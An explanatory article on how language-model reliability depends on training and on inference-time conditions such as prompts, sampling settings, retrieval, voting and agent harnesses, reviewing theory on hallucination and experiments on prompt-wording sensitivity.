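# How Language Model Reliability Depends on Inference-Time Conditions as Well as Training

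## What reliability means and what affects it after training

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Chatbots, coding assistants and automated customer-service agents run on such models. How often a model fails depends partly on its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. It also depends on the conditions in which the model runs: the instructions and documents it receives, the settings that control how it picks words, the amount of computation it may use, and the hardware and software that deliver it to users. Running a trained model is called inference, so these are called inference-time conditions. Differences in these conditions can make the same weights much more reliable in one service than in another.

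### How training sets the weights

Training starts with a very large body of text, which developers cut into tokens (whole words or fragments of words). At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. This stage is pretraining. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes it, pretraining maximises the average, over the training texts, of

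Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; weights)

where xₜ is the token at position t. The formula contains no term for truth. Errors that are common in the data tend to become probable in the model, which is one reason why data quality matters to reliability.

Few developers publish their full training methods. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence does so in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers six models. The team pretrained the largest, with about 375 billion weights, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. It then trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, while raising the amount of text the model can handle at once to 512,000 tokens.

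A model at this point is fluent and knows a great deal, but it does not dependably follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on example requests paired with good answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this step as mostly shaping how the model responds and adding little new ability. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose steps *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model's weights so that the reward model scores its answers higher. This procedure optimises for human preference, which overlaps with correctness but is not the same.

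Training recipes vary widely. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist copies of its largest model, with automatic checks of success as the reward. It then merged the copies into one set of weights and finally fine-tuned the merged model on examples.

After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the system puts whatever a user supplies at run time into the prompt and discards it when the request ends. But Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding model on user interactions, and its *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a new version of the weights every five hours. Experiments such as those in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) go further and let a model edit its own weights. For most services, it is still safe to treat the weights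 as constant during a single answer, though perhaps not from one week to the next.

### How the weights and the context produce an answer

When a request arrives, software assembles the context, which is all the text the model will process before producing its next word. The context usually begins with a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator of the service), followed by the conversation so far and any documents a search has found. The model uses the context and its weights to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which means 250,624 scores at each step for the larger K2-Horizon models. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the context, and repeats until the answer is complete.

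A language model is therefore a conditional probability distribution, p(answer | context; weights). Written out for an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, it is a product:

p(answer | context; weights) = p(y₁ | context; weights) × p(y₂ | context, y₁; weights) × p(y₃ | context, y₁, y₂; weights) × …

Each token a model generates becomes part of the context for the tokens after it. An early mistake can affect the rest of the answer, and two runs that differ in a single token may produce very different answers.

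The best-known setting in the choice of each token is the temperature, T. If the scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5, they are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the top-scoring token, and at zero the software always picks it. Whether this helps depends on the weights, which set the scores. If the top-scoring token is the right one, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of a correct choice from 0.67 to 0.87, but if the right token ranks second, its chance halves from 0.24 to 0.12.

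Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, list several sources of variation that remain. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can change with the number of other requests the server is handling. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digits can determine which one the model picks. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, generally don't let users set the temperature.

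The main inference-time conditions, and the points at which they act, are these:

| Condition | Where it acts | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Opens the context | Operator of the service |
| Wording and format of the request | In the context | User |
| Earlier conversation, including the model's own mistakes | In the context | User and model together |
| Retrieved documents and results from tools | In the context | Operator's search software, outside sources |
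| Reasoning effort (how much the model may think before it answers) | Adds intermediate text to the context | User or operator |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | Between the scores and the chosen token | Operator or developer |
| Serving stack (hardware, batching, caching, number formats, routing between models) | In the calculation itself, and in which weights receive the request | Provider |
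| Harness (the program that supplies prompts, tools and memory) | Around the model, across many steps | Operator |
| Safety layer (filters on what goes in and comes out) | Before the context or after the answer | Operator or provider |

The word "context" covers only some of these conditions. A fuller formula would be p(answer | context; weights, settings), where the settings include the serving stack, but even this omits filters that act on a finished answer. Users interact with a system built around a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

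### What engineers mean by reliability

Software engineers defined reliability long before language models existed. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) adopts their definition from dependability standards, where reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Measuring reliability requires deciding what the service must do, what counts as a failure, what the unit is (one reply, one conversation, an hour of service), and how to recognise a failure. Engineers call the procedure for recognising failures the oracle. For language models, the oracle is often a human rater or another model, and it can be wrong. Changing the rater may therefore change the measured reliability even if the service stays the same.

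In Zhao's hypothetical example of a complete claim, a support service answers billing questions for a specified population of customers, and the chance of a serious failure in one billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%, with a statistical bound on the uncertainty. The claim applies to one version of the service, and Zhao counts the weights, system prompt, sampling, retrieval, filters, caching and routing as parts of that version.

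Reliability is easy to confuse with several related properties, including capability, which is what a system can do at all. Benchmark scores mostly measure capability. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that such scores are not enough to support a claim of reliability, because they do not give the probability that a system will perform correctly, and without unacceptable side effects, across repeated demands.

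Consistency means getting the same outcome when the same request is repeated under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues score it for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task scores 0 if half the attempts succeed, and 1 if they all succeed or all fail, so a high score alone doesn't mean the model performs well.

Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when the request or its surroundings change in ways that should not matter. The same researchers measure it as accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. A model that drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.9, while a model that stays at 40% scores a perfect 1. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. A model that states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though it fails 40% of requests.

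Zhao uses "safety" to mean freedom from intolerable harm and "security" to mean protection against threats such as deliberate attack. A service that makes frequent but harmless errors is unreliable but may be safe, while one that almost never fails can be unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic.

Rabanser and colleagues draw these distinctions differently. They use "reliability" to cover consistency, robustness, predictability (which includes calibration) and safety. They deliberately exclude accuracy, for the good reason that average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails on a known set of tasks from one that fails at random. But an agent could do well on their measure while failing most of its tasks. So although they found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, the failure rate could have fallen a lot, and accuracy did rise over that period.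 The engineers' definition of reliability includes getting the task right, so it is the one that fits a question about how often a system fails.

### Why the conditions belong in the definition

A program can contain many faults and seldom fail. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A fault does no harm until some input activates it, so the failure rate depends on which inputs arrive and how often.

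Engineers describe that pattern of use with an operational profile, a probability distribution over the kinds of request and the conditions that occur in practice. If P(x) is the share of requests of kind x, then

failure rate = Σₓ P(x) × (probability that the service fails on x)

The weights and the settings affect the second factor. Users determine most of the first.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a method that defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks, drawn from a given operational profile, without a failure. The tests included two of reading comprehension: BoolQ, with yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, with multiple-choice questions at high-school level. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9%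 on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%.

Take one group of users who send 80% BoolQ-like questions and 20% RACE-like ones, and a second group with the opposite mix. The success rates follow by simple weighting:

| Model | 80% BoolQ, 20% RACE-H | 20% BoolQ, 80% RACE-H | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 62% | 21 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 85% | 4 points |

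GPT-4o's weights are the same in both columns, yet one group of users sees more than twice as many failures as the other. The gap widens over longer runs. If tasks are independent, the group with fewer failures has about a 17% chance of completing ten in a row, while the other group has less than a 1% chance.

These mixes are illustrative, since Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no records of real use and chose the test weights themselves. GPT-4o's low score is also somewhat suspect, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on RACE-H, and the paper's discussion of its reliability curves places GPT-4o above GPT-4o-mini on that test. The arithmetic holds for any model with uneven abilities, but the 21 points are not an established fact about GPT-4o.

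### Which failures come from the weights and which from the conditions

Some failures come from inference-time conditions alone and would occur with any weights, for example when a filter blocks a correct answer or a length limit cuts it off. Others come from the weights alone, because no reasonable change to the prompt, settings or documents would remove them.

Many failures depend on both training and inference-time conditions. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant whose search function retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and makes a wrong repair, although no single component seems to have broken. A current document would have prevented the failure, and a model trained to check dates quite possibly would have too. Similarly, when a user asks about an event after the end of training, the weights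 lack the fact, but the user gets a wrong answer only if retrieval also fails to supply it. Whether someone attributes such a failure to training or to inference-time conditions depends partly on which of them they can change. For example, an operator who rents a model can rewrite the system prompt but usually cannot retrain the model.

The two reading tests show how to measure the joint effect of model and conditions. GPT-4o scores about 21 points lower on the second mix of questions than on the first, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores about 4 points lower. The difference between these drops, roughly 18 points before rounding, is an interaction between model and question mix. The question mix alone can't explain it, because the mix is the same for both models, and neither can a fixed handicap of GPT-4o, which trails by only about 5 points on the first mix. Detecting such an interaction requires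 varying both the model and the conditions. Results from varying the conditions for a single model may not hold for the next one, and results from comparing models under a single set of conditions may not hold under others.

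## What theory says training and inference can each do

A deployed model's failure rate depends on both its training and the prompts it receives. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds to each prompt and so how sensitive it is to rewording. If a model fails when a question is reworded, different weights might have produced correct answers to both wordings, so one could attribute every failure to training. But with the weights fixed, the failure rate still changes with how often users send the wording that the model gets wrong.

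### Why no fixed share of failures belongs to training

Suppose two models answer the following percentages of questions correctly under two prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Effect of changing the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | −30 |
| Model B | 80 | 78 | −2 |
| Effect of replacing A with B | −10 | +18 | |

Replacing A with B lowers the score by 10 points under prompt 1 and raises it by 18 under prompt 2, so a single number can't summarize the effect of switching models. A is the better choice if more than about 64% of requests use prompt 1, and B is better otherwise.

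Statisticians often divide the variation in such a table among its causes. Here the choice of model accounts for about 3% of the variation, the prompt for 55%, and the interaction between them for 42%. Replacing prompt 2 with one under which A scores 88 and B scores 80 raises the model's share to 98%, although neither model has changed. Any measured share therefore holds only for the models and prompts compared.

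One could equally blame every failure on inference, since weights produce no answers until someone supplies a context and settings. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* sorts research on false answers into work on prompting and work on causes inside the model. That division is a sensible way to look for remedies, but A's 30-point drop falls into both categories.

### Why pretraining leaves errors behind

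A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a prominent theory of why hallucinations occur. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

The argument links generating text to the simpler task of judging whether a text is valid. Divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E, and assume that the training data contain no errors at all. Then build a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. Its verdict on a text counts as "valid" if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors,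 and as "error" otherwise. The theorem is

error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 arises because errors fill only half the test, so each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. The model can also wrongly reject valid texts. It then gives those texts too little probability, and the missing probability goes to errors, apart from the two correction terms.

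The last term, δ, measures a weak form of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and those texts' share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell valid spellings from errors. Birthdays follow none, and each correct date competes with 364 wrong ones. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

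error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose fact appears only once in the data, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Facts that appear once matter because they help to estimate how many never appear, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms matter for small datasets. With δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion. In simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that hallucination did rise roughly in line with the share of facts seen once.

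The theorem about arbitrary facts assumes that correct answers are random and unrelated to one another, that each fact has one written form, and that training prompts resemble those in use. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher where the data contain mistakes, where a fact can be written in several ways, or where the prompts in use differ from those in training. Error rates can be lower where the answers follow a pattern the model can learn, or where the model is not calibrated. An operator can make a model miscalibrated without changing its weights. Suppose a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 40% and spreads the other 60% evenly over 365 dates. Sampling in proportion to these probabilities yields a wrong date almost 60% of the time. Always taking the most probable answer yields "I don't know" every time, which makes δ large enough for the bound to allow an error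 rate of zero.

The bound also leaves some familiar errors unexplained. Invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination even though, as Kalai and colleagues point out, titles of books and articles usually appear many times in training data. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models sometimes also hallucinate because they fail to retrieve or apply their knowledge under a particular prompt.

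### Why grading can sustain errors

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine developers' efforts to reduce hallucinations after pretraining. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above 0. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

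Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the prompt. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. For example, with a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

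The *Nature* version tests two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with and without an instruction that only correct answers earn credit and that the model should therefore guess:

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
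| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Which model is more accurate depends on the prompt, as it does for models A and B. The instruction also nearly quadruples GPT-5-mini's wrong answers but barely changes the number for o4-mini, which was already guessing.

This result shows that accuracy scores can favour a model that makes far more errors, but not that such scores caused o4-mini's guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 theory gives two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for answering anyway, but doesn't separate them empirically. Training can change the habit of guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

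### What abstention and retrieval can change

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the design behind most language models, rather than from incentives. They say a transformer must always continue the text and has no internal representation of what it knows, so it cannot tell when to abstain. They conclude that only an outside system that checks the model's claims can eliminate hallucination.

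The SimpleQA figures count against the strong form of this claim. When GPT-5-mini chose whether to answer, about 43% of its answers were right. Telling it to guess added answers to roughly 62% of the questions but raised the share of all questions it got right by only 5.8 points. Assuming the instruction did not change the answers it was already giving, about 9% of the extra guesses were right. The model was evidently declining the questions it was most likely to get wrong. But more than half of the answers it chose to give were still wrong, so an outside check would have been useful too.

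In an article that ScienceAlert republished from The Conversation, Wei Xing objects on commercial grounds that users want confident answers and that working out whether to abstain takes extra computation. Neither point contradicts the mathematics, but both give companies a reason to let their models keep guessing.

Limited memory can cause errors even where abstention is allowed. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) assumes perfect training data and a finite list of facts, with every claim outside the list counted as false. The model must still store the list in its weights. Suppose it must accept every fact on the list but may wrongly accept a share ε of false claims. When facts are rare among plausible claims, the theorem requires about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. Limiting false acceptances to 1% takes about 6.6 bits per fact, limiting them to 0.1%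 takes about 10, and the requirement grows without limit as ε approaches zero. If memory is fixed, a stricter threshold for answering reduces false claims but also rejects more true ones.

Retrieval avoids this trade-off by keeping the facts outside the weights. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) proves that on some problems every standalone model must err, but a model with access to an oracle need not. The oracle in the proof is correct by definition, whereas a search engine may return nothing or an outdated page. Kalai and colleagues add that ordinary grading still rewards guessing when the search fails, and that searching may not help a model that miscounts the letters in a word.

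In the framework of Das and Srivastava (2026), published in *Innovation*, a model that makes statements absent from its training data cannot avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration, and adding data alone does not solve the problem. This result does not apply to a system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise abstains. It assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which seems reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can work out a new answer from rules. It also treats the prompt as fixed, so it has limited relevance to a model that reads the relevant document before answering.

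### What repetition can do

An operator can also run the same weights several times and take a vote. If a question has two possible answers and each attempt is independently right with probability p, the chance that a majority of five is right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each independent attempt is right with probability p, the majority of five attempts is right about 68% of the time at p = 0.6 and about 32% at p = 0.4. With 101 attempts, these figures become about 98% and 2%. Adding attempts makes the model's more frequent answer more likely to win the vote, whether or not it is right. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, which assumes that voters are equally competent, right more often than wrong, independent, and choosing between exactly two options (*Bridging Dependence*, 2026). With more than two options, the most common answer can be right even when p is below one half, if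 the wrong answers are spread across several options.

The size of a majority also indicates how likely it is to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives this probability as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d), where p is the chance that a single attempt is right and d is the margin of votes. At p = 0.6, a 3–2 majority is right 60% of the time, no better than a single attempt, while a unanimous vote of five is right 88% of the time. A system could therefore abstain when the vote is close.

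Some tasks need only one success, and others need success every time. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

If a model succeeds on 80% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of five succeeds (pass@5) is above 99.9%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is about 33%. A programmer who can run automatic tests on five drafts and keep one that works may benefit from the higher rate, but a company whose agent must handle the same request correctly for five customers in a row can expect that to happen only about 33% of the time.

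Achieving the pass@k rate in practice also requires a way to recognise the successful attempt. Suppose a model is right with probability p on each attempt, a checker accepts all right answers and a share f of wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer that passes. The returned answer is then right with probability p/(p + (1 − p)f), however many attempts the system makes. With f at 10%, that is about 98% for a model that is right 80% of the time, but only 53% for one that is right 10% of the time.

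An average can hide large differences between tasks, which changes all of these results. Compare two models that both average 80%:

| | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds on 80% of attempts | 99.97% | 33% |
| 80% of tasks always succeed and 20% always fail | 80% | 80% |

Voting can even lower accuracy. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 30% of the time on the rest, for an average of 60%. A majority vote over five answers gets about 99% of the first half right but only 16% of the second, which lowers the average to about 58%. More votes would push it toward 50%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, as votes accumulate, the error rate approaches the share of cases in which some shared factor makes each vote more likely to be wrong than right.

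If the correlation between voters' errors is γ, n voters are equivalent to only about n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones, so at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten. Combining different models does not necessarily help. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek predicted the stock market, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent. Running one model repeatedly may add even less. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which used models to predict how individual people would vote, Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of people.

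Unanimous approval by a committee of AI agents can be weaker evidence of quality than a divided vote. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that this can happen when the agents' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

### How errors compound in long tasks

An agent that writes software or books travel may take hundreds of steps. If every step has to be right and each one independently succeeds with probability p, an N-step task succeeds with probability p^N. At 99% per step, the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps.

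*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) states the same idea in terms of time. If the risk of failure is constant, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under the same assumption, higher reliability requires much shorter tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks would reach 80% on tasks of about two and a half hours, and 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes.

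Real tasks can go better or worse than this model predicts. An agent may notice a mistake and repair it, or build on it and make later mistakes more likely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) therefore calls independent compounding a useful null model, not a confirmed law.

A model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) includes recovery. At each step a clean run picks up an error with probability q. A run that contains an error returns to a clean state with probability r, or fails for good with probability b. With the paper's illustrative values of q = 3% and b = 5%, the outcomes after 100 steps work out as follows:

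| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Not yet failed | Free of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 5% |
| 10% | 44% | 36% |
| 50% | 77% | 73% |

The agent makes new mistakes at the same rate in every row. An operator could therefore get much better results on a long task without making any step more accurate, for example by having the harness run tests and send failures back to the model. Better training could also raise r if it taught the model to notice its own errors.

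The agents studied so far seem to have recovered from mistakes fairly rarely. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the agent never recovered to solve the task in 69.5% of runs with a first mistake, and in 38.5% it never flagged the mistake in its written reasoning. Language models made these judgements, so the figures are approximate. Harder tasks may also cause both more mistakes and fewer recoveries, in which case the mistakes would account for only part of the failures.

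### What theory leaves to experiment

These formulas depend on numbers that cannot be derived from theory, including the correlation between repeated attempts, the error rate of a checker, and the chance that an agent repairs a mistake. All three may change with the model, the task and the harness. The bounds on hallucination give a minimum rate under idealised conditions, and a deployed model's rate could be well above it, or below it if the model abstains or retrieves information. Theory also cannot be used to predict how often changing the prompt reverses the ranking of real models.

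## Experiments that change the wording of a prompt

Only experiments can show how often rewording a prompt makes a real model fail. Researchers usually take a benchmark with known answers, change the form of each prompt while keeping the questions and the model's weights fixed, and compare the share of correct answers before and after. Harder questions or different training therefore can't explain a drop in accuracy. The drop could still occur because a change accidentally altered a question's meaning, the scoring program missed a correct answer, or results varied by chance between runs.

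### Early tests of formatting

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only details that should not matter, such as colons, spaces, line breaks, capital letters and the labels on answer options. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks and measured the gap in accuracy between the best format and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, but gaps reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

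The gap between the best and worst formats grows as researchers try more formats. With 320 formats, the largest gap for LLaMA-2-70B was 87.6 points. The median is therefore a better guide to what an operator risks by picking a format without testing it.

Formats that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B scored at least 2 points higher than the other under one format, it scored at least 2 points lower under another format about 14% of the time.

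### What Brittlebench changed

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, ran a broader test at Meta, which they updated in October 2026. They altered prompts in four ways:

| Kind of change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, deleted small words such as "of", split or merged words, extra spaces |
| Padding | Five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt |
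| Augmentation | An added persona, emotional phrase or explanation |
| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new sentence structure, or free rewording |

Six of the eight benchmarks were multiple-choice: MMLU (academic and professional subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two were HumanEval (writing short programs) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and six models from the Llama and Qwen families, whose weights anyone can download.

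A change counted as preserving meaning if the correct answer stayed the same and the prompt still contained everything needed to reach it. Three experts checked samples of the four riskiest changes, which were typos, deleted words, merged words and split words. GPT-5, which agreed with the experts in 94% of cases, checked 2,400 examples and found only five failures, such as a change that broke up the phrase "greater than". Altered meaning therefore explains very little of the results on the multiple-choice benchmarks, though the check did not cover HumanEval or GSM8K.

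The default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of being selected for typos. This is far more than most users would produce, and it can make a question hard to read even when its meaning hasn't changed.

### Which changes did the most harm

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples.

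| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

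Typos alone lowered every model's score by 4.3 to 9.3 points. Larger models in the same family lost slightly less from word-level changes, but they still lost points. Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5, and both Llama 3.1 models scored higher with every kind of paraphrase. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions clearer.

Nearly every change except padding lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, including spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude's by only 0.2. A loss this uniform might come from a difference between batches of runs rather than from the wording. The estimates are also imprecise because they average only six benchmarks. The 95% interval for the word-level loss runs from about 4 to 17 points for GPT-5 and from about 4 to 10 for Claude.

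Word-level changes lowered Llama 3.3 70B's HumanEval score from 47.6% to 1.8% and Qwen3 32B's from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models often copied broken words from the prompt into their programs, which then would not run. Splitting a variable's name arguably changes a programming task, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary requests. On GSM8K, the same kind of change lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by only 3.2 points, while augmentation raised its score by 11.8 points.

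Changes can also compound. When the researchers applied two changes one after the other to MMLU questions, Qwen3 8B's score fell by up to about 45 points, and the size of the drop depended on which change they applied first.

A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, including cases where two closely matched models just swapped places. For most changes, the correlation between the rankings before and after was above 0.8, where 1 means identical rankings. It was only 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt was padded with quotation marks or line breaks and contained no worked examples. Someone choosing between two models with similar scores should therefore test several wordings, while a large lead is more likely to remain when the wording changes.

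### How much of the variation comes from wording

Romanou and colleagues also separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the questions. Let Y be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it does not, let D stand for the question, and let P stand for the version of the prompt. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

Let pᵢ be the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly. The first term is the variance of pᵢ across questions, which is high when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second term is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is zero if, for every question, the model gets all versions right or all versions wrong. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the sum of the two.

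This score is easy to misread as a failure rate. Consider two hypothetical models:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right under every wording | 60% | 90% |
| Questions right under half the wordings | 20% | 10% |
| Questions wrong under every wording | 20% | 0% |
| Average accuracy | 70% | 95% |
| Share of variance due to wording | 24% | 53% |

Model D is more accurate and changes its result on fewer questions, but prompt wording accounts for more than twice as large a share of its variance. The share is high because Model D's results vary little for other reasons.

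In Brittlebench, wording accounted for about half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds because the researchers ran each version of each question only once, so the effect of wording includes any variation between a model's answers to identical prompts. Harsher typos would also raise the shares.

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the results may not hold for the same model at higher settings. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since.

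### How much is an artefact of scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates, which varied the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format. A common way to score multiple-choice tests is to take the option the model gives the highest probability, regardless of what the model writes. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether Gemma 2's written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

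The rankings of four open models on ARC-Challenge also became more consistent across templates, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of mathematics problems, where the scoring program could already recognise equivalent expressions, the program and the judge gave similarly stable results.

The objection weakens the most dramatic early figures, since Sclar and colleagues mostly used probability scoring. Their other method was also rigid, because it required the output to begin with the expected answer. But the same failure can occur in a deployed service. If an operator's software extracts answers by a fixed rule, a correct answer in the wrong format is a failure for the user.

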